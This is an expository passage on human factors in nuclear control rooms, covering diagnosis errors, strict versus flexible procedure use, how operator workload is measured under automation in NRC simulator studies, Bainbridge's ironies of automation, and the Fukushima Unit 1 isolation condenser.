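The Palo Verde crew changed course, but crews often find this difficult. In 1984 David Woods reported on 23 experienced nuclear crews in 99 simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their own mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their mistakes in identifying the plant's state, which were noticed only by somebody else.

One likely reason is that the two kinds of mistake produce different feedback. An operator who starts the wrong pump soon sees that the wrong flow has changed, but one with the wrong explanation can often fit new readings into it, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe and the core temperatures.

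Rasmussen describes a similar pattern among technicians repairing electronic equipment. As soon as a reading pointed to a smaller area they knew how to search, they switched to searching it. After this "point of no return", they ignored earlier hints of a quicker route. Yes-or-no checks of the panel have the same weakness, because the operator looks for what the current guess predicts and may not look for evidence against it.

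Heavy workload probably makes this worse. Conscious reasoning is slow and relies on short-term memory, so a busy operator can consider only a few readings and explanations at a time. Trying the most probable explanation first is sensible under time pressure, and Rasmussen doubted that designers could realistically force operators to do otherwise. A safety officer might prefer them to start with the most dangerous one. If a harmless fault is twenty times as likely as a dangerous one, an operator who checks for the harmless fault first will usually be right, but will be slower to find the dangerous fault when it occurs.

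Sharing the diagnosis can help if the others have information or ideas of their own. The crew at Three Mile Island had believed for two hours that the valve was closed, but the supervisor who arrived late had not. Massaiu describes a simulator study of American crews in which one crew divided parts of the procedures among its members, reconsidered its diagnosis as the event developed, and sought information from staff outside the control room.

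Another crew in that study lost a chance to reconsider because of a gap in communication rather than poor reasoning. Following the procedure, the crew sent someone to measure radiation in the pipes used to sample water from the steam generators. Field staff would then phone to ask the control room to open the sampling valves so that water could reach the pipes. The crew waited until the procedure explicitly allowed this, forgot about it, and never opened the valves, so it never got the evidence.

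### Following procedures or reasoning beyond them

Building on work by Emilie Roth and colleagues, Massaiu describes three views of how closely operators should follow emergency procedures. The first is that procedures should give detailed instructions for everything, so if a crew has to improvise, the procedure needs rewriting. The second is that procedures cannot cover everything, but following them strictly will still prevent core damage. Proponents of this view accept that the response may sometimes be slow, because they consider this safer than letting crews improvise and get it wrong. The third is that procedures are a systematic approach that works only if operators understand their purpose and can adapt them.

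The Halden laboratory, which has a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor, produced some of the best evidence on this dispute. In one study, 14 Swedish crews faced a ruptured tube without the usual radiation readings, much like the Palo Verde crew. Nine used their own reasoning to enter the correct recovery procedure, although its formal entry condition had not been met. In this scenario and another difficult one, crews that made such decisions mostly succeeded, while those that strictly followed the procedures mostly failed, typically because they took too long.

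Some analysts attribute this to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures. Halden therefore tested five crews from three American plants, where strict compliance was the norm. In one scenario, cooling water leaked outside the containment, and the actions in the emergency procedures could not isolate the leak. Massaiu lists 13 further actions that at least one crew took to find or stop it, such as sending staff to look for it or consulting plant diagrams. Three crews took 11 or 12 of these actions, one took three and one took only one. The crew that took three came from the same plant as two of the most active crews, so plant policy does not fully explain the difference.

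The stricter American crews did worse overall, with more delays, smaller safety margins and avoidable releases of radioactivity. They were not consistently faster either. In a scenario with two leaking steam generators, crews that followed the procedure to the letter isolated only one.

These results suggest that strict compliance isn't always safer, but they don't show that it is worse in general. The researchers designed the American scenarios so that literal compliance would cause trouble, and five crews is a small sample. Less proficient crews also tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. Some crews may therefore have been strict because they were already struggling, and telling them to use their judgment might not have helped.

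Whether crews should follow procedures strictly or flexibly depends partly on how often the procedures fit the emergency. Suppose, using invented figures, that strict crews always succeed when the procedure fits and fail half the time when it does not. Flexible crews fail only a fifth of the time when it does not fit, but they also fail in 2 percent of the emergencies where it does. Flexible crews would then fail less often overall if the procedure was wrong for more than one emergency in 16, and more often if it was wrong for fewer.

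| Emergencies in 100 that the procedure does not fit | Failures by strict crews | Failures by flexible crews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.9 + 1.0 = 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8 |

The simulator studies mostly tested situations the procedures did not fit, where flexibility has the advantage. They provide much less evidence on how often flexible crews spoil a response that was already working. Massaiu cites reviews in which most significant events at nuclear plants involved conditions that operators or procedures had not anticipated, which supports the case for flexibility. But events that procedures anticipate are less likely to become significant, so the reviews probably overstate how often procedures fail to fit.

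Three Mile Island also supports both the case for strict procedures and the case for operator judgment. The crew overrode an automatic system that was correctly supplying cooling water, and a strict rule against cutting the water would have protected the core. But they also had no procedure that fitted the situation, and needed to work out for themselves that a valve was open. A sensible compromise would be to make it very hard to depart from steps that protect the core, and to give crews more freedom in how they diagnose the fault and order less urgent work.

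Automating the procedures would enforce compliance more firmly, but Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that more automation did not consistently reduce workload. Giving crews more freedom would require training them to use it, but Massaiu found that existing training did not specifically address how well operators make decisions when the procedures do not fully cover an event.

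## How mental workload is measured and whether automation lowers it

Companies that apply for an American reactor licence have to show the NRC that operators will have neither too much to do nor too little. Nobody can observe mental workload directly, so researchers infer it from operators' own reports, their performance, and their heart and brain activity. These measures often disagree, partly because researchers do not agree on what workload is. The NRC's *Workload, Situation Awareness, and Teamwork*, a 2015 guide for the staff who review applications, calls workload a "fuzzy" concept with no universally accepted definition.

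### Asking the operator

Most people who measure mental workload use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire filled in after a task. It has six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number counts as more workload on every scale.

The simpler way to score it is to average the ratings:

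unweighted score = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6

In the original version, each person also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5:

weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

For example, in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues reported these average ratings from students who followed an emergency procedure with two forms of automation. The weights are only illustrative.

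| Scale | Management by consent | Management by exception | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 37.0 | 38.6 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 17.3 | 21.9 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 19.1 | 28.1 | 4 |
| Performance | 21.2 | 22.5 | 2 |
| Effort | 20.7 | 25.8 | 3 |
| Frustration | 18.5 | 18.0 | 1 |
| **Unweighted score** | **22.3** | **25.8** | |
| **Weighted score** | **25.6** | **29.7** | |

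Under consent, the six ratings add up to 133.8, and dividing by 6 gives an unweighted score of 22.3. The weighted products add up to 384.4, and dividing by 15 gives a weighted score of 25.6. Time pressure was 9 points higher under exception, but the unweighted score was only 3.5 points higher, so someone who read only the overall score could miss the main difference between the two designs.

The questionnaire also depends on memory. An operator who had one frantic minute in a quiet hour has to cover both with a single rating. Researchers can instead ask for ratings from 1 to 5 during the task, a method called Instantaneous Self-Assessment. This captures more of the variation in workload, but it interrupts the work, and a single rating does not show what kind of demand caused the load.

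### Spare capacity, hearts, brains and time

Another approach is to give people a second task, such as tapping a gauge whenever its reading drops below a limit. If the main task takes up most of their attention, they should respond to the gauge more slowly or miss it. The method assumes that they try equally hard at the second task throughout, because someone who decides that the gauge does not matter will look overloaded.

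Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, usually falls as mental effort rises. But talking, breathing, posture and movement also change it, and operators talk and move a lot.

Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity in frequency bands. As mental work gets harder, theta (4–8 cycles per second) and beta (14–30) usually increase and alpha (9–13) decreases. Another sensor shines near-infrared light through the forehead to estimate blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which tends to rise with effort. This sensor's wires get in the way of an operator who has to walk along a panel.

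Designers can estimate workload before a control room is built by dividing the time a set of tasks requires by the time available. If an operator has two minutes to do 90 seconds of work, the ratio is 0.75. If the ratio is above 1, the operator cannot finish in time. The calculation works well for actions such as opening valves but poorly for monitoring. When an operator has to watch a gauge for five minutes, the ratio is 1 if the whole period counts as work and near 0 if only a few glances count, and neither figure reflects how tiring it is to keep watching.

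### Three tasks in a simulated power loss

In 2012 the NRC started a research programme called the Human Performance Test Facility, because much of its guidance on control rooms rested on studies of aviation and defence. With the University of Central Florida, it built experiments around a simulated pressurized water reactor that had lost all its alternating-current power. The researchers reduced the emergency procedure to three kinds of task:

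- **Checking:** find an instrument or control and confirm once that it is in the right state.
- **Detection:** find a gauge and keep watching it for a change, typically for five minutes.
- **Response implementation:** find a control and move it in the required direction.

*Supplemental Exploratory Analyses of Sensitivity of Workload Measures* (Hughes, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared results from the first four studies. The participants were 81 students at desktop computers, 71 students at large touchscreens, 18 former operators at touchscreens, and 30 former operators at the conventional panels of a full-scope simulator.

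The researchers used students because licensed operators are hard to recruit, especially in whole crews, and small samples can miss real differences. They removed 43 percent of the controls from the panels and gave the rest plainer names, to make the job about as hard for students as the full version was for operators. Because real crews can reach a good outcome in many ways, a researcher played the supervisor and told participants what to do, so that everyone would follow the same steps.

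Overall, the results suggest that detection was the most demanding task. On the desktop, students rated its workload highest and communicated less accurately while doing it. Brain oxygen was higher during detection than during checking in all four samples, although beta activity suggested the opposite. The table gives average changes from a resting baseline.

| Participants | Brain oxygen, right side: checking | Detection | Beta activity: checking | Detection |
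|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 students, desktop | −1.1% | −0.1% | +15% | +4% |
| 71 students, touchscreen | +2.2% | +4.1% | +77% | +34% |
| 18 former operators, touchscreen | +2.1% | +3.7% | +63% | +32% |
| 30 former operators, hard panels | +1.7% | +2.1% | +133% | +116% |

The differences between tasks were statistically reliable in the first three samples but not on the hard panels. Only one operator in each pair wore the oxygen sensor, so the figures for former operators come from at most 9 people in one group and 15 in the other.

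The researchers explain the conflict by treating detection as a vigilance task, in which the effort of watching for a rare change raises the oxygen reading while falling alertness lowers beta. This fits the vigilance research, but if a higher reading means effort and a lower one means fading attention, almost any result can count as evidence that detection is hard. The ratings and the communication problems are therefore more convincing than the brain data alone.

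*Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines the 48 former operators more closely. The operators asked for instructions to be repeated more than twice as often during detection as during checking. They also gave detection the highest workload ratings overall, though the balance-of-plant operators on the hard panels did not.

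Those balance-of-plant operators had 39 steps, only one of which was detection. Their partners, the reactor operators, had 30 steps, five of them detection, but reported a higher overall workload. This suggests that the kind of work can matter more than the amount. But on the touchscreens, where both operators had eight steps of each kind, the balance-of-plant operators reported the higher workload, so something else about the two roles must matter too.

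The three tasks leave out much of what makes an operator's job difficult. All are skill-based or rule-based in Rasmussen's terms, which is why students can learn them in a short training session. Nobody had to diagnose a fault or choose between procedures. The similar results from students and former operators justify using students to study these tasks, but not to study diagnosis.

### When ratings and bodies disagree

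Dickerson and Hughes Green (2025), in *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations*, reanalysed some of the same data to compare desktops, touchscreens and hard panels. They concluded that both students and former operators underestimated their workload relative to the physiological measures.

At the touchscreen, the students had higher brain oxygen than at the desktop and picked the correct control less often in the detection and response tasks. Yet they reported more effort at the desktop, where they had to zoom and scroll to find what they needed. Their heart-rate variability also suggested a heavier load at the desktop, so the brain oxygen results conflicted with both the heart-rate results and the students' ratings.

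Dickerson and Hughes Green report that the former operators had higher brain oxygen at the touchscreen than at the hard panels, particularly during detection, but the earlier analysis by Hughes and colleagues found no reliable difference. The ratings were also mixed. Frustration averaged 35 out of 100 at the touchscreen and 18 at the hard panels, but ratings given during the tasks were higher at the hard panels.

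These data do not support the word "underestimated." A questionnaire score of 20 and a 3 percent rise in brain oxygen have no common unit, so nobody can say that one is too low for the other. Researchers can still compare how two measures rank the same conditions. The rankings here often differed, which is a good reason not to approve a control room based on a questionnaire alone.

Some of the extra work at the touchscreen may have been physical. Participants tended to need more attempts to operate controls well above or below shoulder height. Raising or lowering the screen might reduce those extra attempts, but it would do little to reduce the effort of watching a gauge.

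### Consent against exception

The first four studies involved no automated help with the procedure. Watkins and colleagues added it in two more experiments, which the NRC published in September 2025. In the first, 45 students with no nuclear experience each worked through the procedure twice, once under management by consent and once under management by exception, with the order balanced across students. Researchers played the other two members of the crew.

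A separate screen showed the procedure, which had 17 checking steps, four detection steps and four response steps. The automation assisted with all of them, and in the exception condition, students had a set time to override it. The researchers told students that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect, and had it give wrong answers on two of the checking steps. Meanwhile, students had to watch 12 other gauges and tap any that fell below 20 percent, which happened ten times in each run.

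The researchers expected exception to reduce workload. The main results were:

| Measure | Consent | Exception | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 22.2 | 25.4 | No |
| Temporal demand, out of 100 | 19.1 | 28.1 | Yes |
| Rating during checking, out of 5 | 1.41 | 1.76 | Yes, for the three tasks together |
| Rating during response, out of 5 | 1.24 | 1.62 | See above |
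| Rating during detection, out of 5 | 1.59 | 1.51 | See above |
| Theta activity, rise from rest | 419% | 580% | Yes |
| Heart-rate variability, rise from rest | 64% | 35% | Yes |
| Brain oxygen | | | No |
| Average response time, all tasks | 8.8 s | 7.3 s | Yes |
| Response time, checking | 6.1 s | 4.7 s | Part of the overall difference |
| Response time, response implementation | 8.6 s | 6.9 s | Part of the overall difference |

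(The overall NASA-TLX scores differ slightly from those in the worked example, probably because one more student answered the performance scale.)

Students were faster under exception but felt more time pressure. They also tended to respond faster to the extra gauges, though this difference was not reliable. Trust in the automation was about the same in both conditions. A separate questionnaire about 14 mental processes showed a difference in only one, recognizing words by sound, which is about what chance would produce.

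The time pressure result is the strongest evidence that exception increased workload, and it remains statistically significant after correction for testing seven questionnaire scores. The difference in overall score was not reliable, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 points lower under exception to 7.2 points higher. This range makes a large reduction in workload unlikely, at least for students doing these tasks.

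The physiological results deserve more caution. Heart-rate variability rose above its resting level in both conditions. If lower variability means more workload, the students found both versions of the emergency less demanding than resting, which is hard to believe. Movement and speech probably affected the readings. The theta results varied widely between people and depended on how the researchers grouped the electrodes. One grouping gave the 419 and 580 percent in the table, and another gave 321 and 705 percent.

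The experiment also had no manual condition, so it tested only whether one form of automation was easier than another, not whether either was easier than manual control.

### Why fewer approvals could mean more work

Watkins and colleagues suggest that students under exception had to track how long they had left to override the automation. The ratings fit this idea fairly well. They rose for checking and response, which took a few seconds, but not for detection, where a short deadline at the end of a long watch would matter less. The researchers did not test the idea directly by varying the length of the override period.

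They also suggest that students had to divide their visual attention between the automation and the extra gauges. That should have slowed responses to the gauges under exception, but responses tended to speed up, which counts against this explanation.

The researchers note that students may have rated checking higher because there were 17 checking steps and only four of each of the other kinds. This could explain a difference between tasks, but not one between consent and exception, because both had the same number of each kind of step.

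A faster pace may also raise workload. Seventeen checks take about 103 seconds at 6.1 seconds each and about 79 seconds at 4.7 seconds each. If each check needs the same amount of thought, the student does the same thinking about 30 percent faster, which raises the load during the task even though the total time falls.

Management by exception also saves less work than it appears to, because the operator no longer has to approve each step but still has to judge whether it is right. Suppose three proposals appear together and each takes 20 seconds to check, or 60 seconds in all. Under management by consent, if the plant can safely wait three minutes, the ratio of time required to time available is 60 ÷ 180, or 0.33. Under management by exception with a 30-second limit, it is 60 ÷ 30, or 2, and the operator can properly check only one proposal and half of another before all three go ahead.

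Operators can escape this pressure by checking less, which lowers their workload but also their chance of catching a mistake. A low workload score under exception could therefore mean that the design is good or that the operator has stopped checking. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure how many of the automation's errors operators catch as well as how busy they feel.

### A second experiment with very little to do

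The second experiment tested 31 students, all using management by consent. This time the researchers tried to vary the workload by changing how much help students got in finding controls. The screen highlighted the exact control they needed in the easier version, and a larger area containing it in the harder one.

The researchers also added 20 steps based on load following, in which a plant changes its output to match demand on the grid. The automation proposed a rate of change, and students accepted it if it was below 50 megawatts per minute and rejected it if it was above. The automation was wrong on six of the 45 steps in total.

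The harder version was only slightly harder. Mental demand rose from 24 to 31, but the overall NASA-TLX score barely moved, from 17.1 to 17.4, and ratings during the task did not change reliably. Average response time to the extra gauges rose from 7.9 to 11.7 seconds, but only 14 students had complete timing data, and the harder version had no reliable effect on response times overall.

Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between versions.

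| Task | Accuracy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Power change | 97% | 14.6 s |
| Checking | 94% | 17.2 s |
| Response implementation | 92% | 23.8 s |
| Detection | 83% | 4.0 s |
| Watching the extra gauges | 58% | 9.8 s |

Detection had the lowest accuracy of the main tasks but the fastest responses, whereas in the previous experiment its responses were the slowest of the three. This reversal probably has little to do with workload. In the second experiment, the automation took ten seconds to give its answer on a checking step, and students who waited for it would look slow. Response times are useful for comparing two versions of the same task, but not different tasks.

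Students missed about four in ten of the drops on the extra gauges. Under the second-task method, that many misses implies they had little attention to spare, yet they rated their workload as very low. Students who did well on the main tasks also tended to do well on the gauges, so they do not seem to have sacrificed one for the other. Watkins and colleagues think underload is a more likely explanation. Brain oxygen fell below its resting level during every task, and slow brain waves increased, which can be a sign of falling alertness.

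If that is right, an operator with time to spare may still monitor poorly. But some students may have cared less about the gauges, since no automation helped with them and missing one had no effect on the simulated plant. A trained operator would have stronger reasons to pay attention. The researchers also reported reliance scores of 94 percent for checking and 47 percent for detection. The checking score actually measures accuracy, because their formula counted correctly rejecting the automation's advice as relying on it.

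### Where automation has brought relief

An average score of about 17 is low even for this research programme, whose earlier studies without automation had a median of around 30, according to Watkins and colleagues. The tasks and participants were not identical, so this is weak evidence that automated help with a procedure can lower workload compared with doing everything by hand.

Other nuclear studies that they review found similar results, with exceptions. Jou and colleagues (2009) found that automation reduced workload and errors when people shut down a simulated reactor, but did not reduce workload when they reset alarms. A shutdown involves a long series of actions, so automation has more work to remove, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues (2006) found that automatic alarm resetting was faster and took less effort than manual resetting. Experienced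 operators still preferred to reset alarms by hand.

Studies of procedure formats also report some reductions in workload. Qing and colleagues (2021) found that more automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper but worsened situation awareness. Hall and colleagues (2023) compared three levels of computer-based procedure in a simplified reactor simulator. The two more advanced levels improved performance and reduced workload in some cases compared with the most basic one.

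Moving from paper to a screen can change several parts of the job at once, which may be why the results vary.

| Procedure format | Work it can remove | Work it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic copy of the paper | Turning pages and finding the right document | Opening, scrolling and arranging windows |
| Procedure with live plant data | Looking up readings and keeping track of the current step | Judging whether the displayed reading is genuine |
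| Procedure that carries out steps | Finding and operating controls | Following the automation, knowing its mode and catching its errors |

An electronic copy of a paper procedure may bring little benefit if it takes up a screen that the operator needs for something else, as some operators at Olkiluoto 3 complained. An electronic procedure that looks up 20 readings for the operator could save a great deal of searching. How much automation lowers workload depends on how much work the old format required, so a study that compares automation with slow paper procedures is more likely to find a reduction than one that compares two advanced systems.

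### When load falls, changes or moves

Automation lowers mental workload most clearly when it takes over a whole task and the operator does not have to approve each step. An ordinary water-level controller does this when the plant is at full power, and workload stays lower as long as the controller works and the operator can trust it without checking every valve movement.

When the operator remains responsible for each decision, automation mostly replaces doing tasks with checking them. This can still reduce the total work if checking is much quicker. Suppose an operator needs 40 seconds to find and adjust a valve, but only 10 to confirm that the automation has chosen the right valve and setting. Over 12 such steps, the work falls from eight minutes to two. If confirming each choice requires opening several displays and takes 45 seconds, the work rises to nine minutes.

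Workload can also move from one person to another. With a paper procedure, a supervisor typically reads out a step and an operator finds the reading and reports it. If a computerized procedure displays the reading on the supervisor's screen, the operator has less to do, but the supervisor now has to judge the reading as well as direct the crew. If the supervisor's workload score rises from 40 to 55 while those of two operators fall from 40 to 25, the crew's average drops from 40 to 35, even though the person coordinating the emergency is busier than before.

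The NRC's experiments could not detect such a change, because a researcher played the supervisor from a script and nobody measured that person's workload. The experiments also lasted only about an hour, while a real shift can last 12 hours. A test of a new control room would need complete crews and separate workload scores for each member, including the supervisor, and would have to run long enough for quiet periods to have an effect.

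## Taking over when the automation fails

Quiet periods also have an effect that a workload score does not capture: an operator who supervises a plant for months gets very little practice in running it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, built an argument on this about what happens when the automation fails. By November 2016 about 1,800 scholarly works had cited it, according to Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. The argument has four premises:

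1. Automation leaves the operator two jobs, which are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires practised manual skill, usable knowledge of how the plant behaves, and a current picture of what it is doing.
3. Monitoring gives the operator little chance to practise the skill, use the knowledge or build the picture.
4. The need to take over usually arises when something is already wrong, so the plant needs unusual handling.

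An operator who takes over therefore needs more skill than an ordinary manual operator, but probably has less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the largest investment in training because their operators rarely have to intervene.

The plant may be in a bad state when the operator takes over, partly because an automatic controller can mask a fault until it can no longer compensate. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot had been compensating for a failing engine without the pilot noticing. When the autopilot stopped flying, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

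Researchers describe an operator who has lost the current knowledge or practised skill needed to take over as out of the loop.

### The current picture of the plant

Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building a picture that included readings along with predictions and plans, such as when a tank would be full and what they meant to do then. An operator who has to act before building this picture can use only the few facts at hand.

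This observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an operator arriving from home knows nothing about the last few hours, whereas a supervising operator has been in the room and may have worked hard to keep up, as the Canadian operators did. How far the comparison holds depends on how much an operator can learn about the plant's state by watching.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes a study of how people take over when automation fails. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept beforehand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had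 shifted from working things out themselves to passively taking in what the system gave them.

Kaber and Endsley's own experiment complicates this explanation. They had 30 students play a game in which the player had to eliminate moving boxes before they reached the centre of the screen. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing the work, from manual control to full automation. In some trials the computer handed control to the student at three random moments, for one minute each time. In others the researchers froze the game and asked the student about the state of the game.

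After a handover, students who had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes than students who had been picking one box at a time. Kaber and Endsley think this was because planning ahead had drawn attention away from what was happening at the time, including the failure.

However, students understood the state of the game better when the computer chose the strategy, even under full automation, than when they did everything by hand. In one arrangement, the student and the computer drew up options together, and the computer then chose one and carried it out. Students who worked this way understood the game well but recovered poorly when the automation failed. A person can apparently follow what the automation is doing and still take over from it badly.

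Playing a game with coloured boxes is very different from working in a control room, and the students did not have to diagnose anything. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Experiments conflict on whether people detect faults sooner by controlling or by watching. William Rouse's explanation was that controlling helps only if it leaves enough attention to spare. Bainbridge cites work by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young that fits this explanation. They found that overall control was better by hand when there was a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge also allows that manual operators might be just as poor as supervisors at noticing changes in readings they are not using.

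### Skill and knowledge

In process-control studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Much of the skill is in judging how large a correction to make and when. Bainbridge thought this judgment was especially likely to deteriorate without use.

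Suppose a water level is 10 cm too low, and each correction takes a few minutes to show its full effect. A correction of the right size restores the level in one move, but an operator who makes every correction 80 percent too large sends the level 8 cm too high, then 6.4 cm too low, then 5.1 cm too high, and it is still about 4 cm too low after the fourth correction. If the corrections are more than twice the right size, each swing is larger than the last.

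The swings tire the operator and also make faults harder to recognize, because when the level overshoots, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. A fault can also change how large a correction should be. If a damaged valve lets through twice the usual flow for each turn, a correction that used to bring the level back to target will now swing it from 10 cm too low to 10 cm too high, and the next one will swing it back.

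How much skill people lose depends on the task and on how long they go without practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance was on average 1.4 standard deviations worse than just after training. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person would then rank in about the bottom tenth of a freshly trained group. The loss was larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. These studies covered many kinds of work, and the average may not apply to an operator who spent ten years at a panel before the automation arrived.

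Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference between manual and mental skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments.

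These results suggest that Bainbridge's argument is stronger for knowledge than for manual skill, although airline pilots usually still take off and land by hand, and many plant operators have no equivalent practice. Bainbridge expected knowledge to suffer because people retrieve what they know more easily if they use it often, and because they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice therefore leaves them with facts that they can't connect to the job and soon forget.

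The loss could also take a generation to appear. In 1983, many people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. If so, a plant's good record in its first years of automation is weak evidence of how its crews will cope after the last manual operators retire.

### From quiet to overload

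An operator who takes over has to do the automatic controller's work, find out what went wrong and rebuild a mental picture of the plant, all at once. The German dispatchers described earlier found the sudden change from calm to pressure especially exhausting. Ephrath and Young observed that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment.

Operators who need time to understand the situation and who lack practice have a higher ratio of time required to time available. In a hypothetical fault that calls for six minutes of actions, the operator might first need five minutes to understand the situation, and lack of practice might add three minutes of corrections. The total time required would then be 14 minutes.

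| Time before damage | Actions only | With time to reorient | With extra corrections too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

With the faster fault, the operator would run out of time or start acting before understanding the situation. A designer who counted only the actions would wrongly conclude that the operator could deal with it comfortably. With half an hour available, even the out-of-practice operator has time to spare.

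People may also take over at a bad moment. Bainbridge quotes H. W. Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer handle most of the work of assigning tasks when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. They therefore missed the chance to practice when the work was easy.

But automation that keeps working during an emergency can reduce the overload. In a study by Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more deeply when the aircraft malfunctioned, presumably because they did not also have to fly it. They reported planning less deeply when the problem was in the environment and the autopilot was handling it. The overload is therefore likely to be worst when the automation has failed, or when one fault disables both the plant equipment and its controls.

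### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

That happened at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, on 11 March 2011. The plant's Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor after it is cut off from the turbine. Steam from the reactor flows to a heat exchanger higher in the building, condenses and returns to the reactor as water. According to the American Nuclear Society, natural circulation drives the flow, and opening a valve on the return line starts it.

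An earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. and the reactor shut down automatically. TEPCO, the plant's owner, reports that both condensers started by themselves at about 2:52. At 3:03 the operators closed the return valves because the reactor was cooling faster than the 55 °C per hour their procedures allowed. They then controlled the pressure with one condenser by opening and closing its valve. At about 3:37, after the tsunami flooded the plant, Unit 1 lost all its electrical power, and the instruments, alarm lights and room lights went out.

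The loss of power also stopped the condenser. Its fail-safe logic treated lost control power as a sign of a possible broken pipe and signalled the valves to close, which would keep radioactive steam from escaping but also cut off the cooling. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), the operators at first assumed that the condenser was working. They could not see the valve positions from the control room, and when they tried to check in the plant, radiation and blocked access stopped them.

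At around 6 p.m. some battery power returned, and indicator lights showed two of the valves closed. One of them was normally open, so the operators began to suspect that the loss of power had closed all four valves. At 6:18 they opened the two they could control, hoping that the two inside the containment had not closed completely. They heard steam and inferred that the condenser was running. A few minutes later they closed one of the valves again, partly because they feared that the condenser's tank was running out of water. When TEPCO inspected the tank that October, it was 65 percent full, according to the company's *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011).

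By then it was probably too late for the condenser to save the core. TEPCO (2011) quotes a newspaper report of an analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which found that the core would not have melted if the condenser had restarted within an hour of the tsunami. After the power failed, the operators saw no valve lights for nearly two and a half hours.

The operators also had very little experience. *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report*, from the campaign group behind Nuke Info Tokyo, quotes the Japanese government's investigators as finding that nobody at the plant had many years' experience of running the condenser, including in training and inspection. Operators had apparently passed on what little they knew by word of mouth. They had received some training, but the investigators did not believe it had been effective.

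| Problem at Unit 1 | Main source |
|---|---|
| Operators could not see valve positions, water level or pressure | Lost electrical power |
| The condenser's valves closed when it was needed | Automatic protection designed for a broken pipe |
| Operators did not realize at first that the valves had closed | Lost instruments, and little experience or effective training |
| Emergency procedures did not fit the situation | Planning that assumed a working control panel |
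| Staff could not check the valves in the plant | Restricted access and radiation |

Bainbridge's point about usable knowledge applies here. Someone who knew the fail-safe logic thoroughly could have inferred from the blackout alone that the valves had probably closed. That knowledge would not have restored the power to open them, but it would have given the crew a reason to look immediately for other ways to cool the core. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, was worried enough to report to Tokyo at once that emergency cooling had failed, and at about 5:10 he told staff to prepare to inject water by other means.

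The case fits less well with the idea that supervising had left the crew without up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state, because they had been working the condenser's valve by hand for about half an hour before the tsunami. Their knowledge went out of date because the instruments failed, which would also have happened in a plant under full manual control if its gauges had needed electricity. Some gauges didn't need it. The Investigation Committee's final report describes a pressure gauge in the reactor building whose needle moves as water pressure bends a tube, but somebody had to go there to read it.

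A shortage of people was not the main problem. TEPCO records 24 operators in the control room shared by Units 1 and 2, 14 on duty and ten from a work management group. The committee's chair, Yotaro Hatamura, warned at a 2011 briefing against blaming people for missing options that became clear only after investigators had pieced together what happened. TEPCO also says that closing the valves before the tsunami was not an error, because the procedures required it.

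### How far the replies succeed

Engineers can reply that automation should handle any fault too fast for a person, and Bainbridge agreed. Even an operator in full manual control could not respond in time to a failure that unfolds within seconds and without warning. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought that nobody should build the plant.

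This removes the need for a takeover in those cases, provided the designers have foreseen them. At Unit 1, the automatic shutdown worked, but the fuel kept producing heat and the crew still had to cool it. A protective system, also fast and automatic, closed the condenser's valves, which made cooling the fuel harder. The operators then had to know what the automation had done as well as what the plant was doing.

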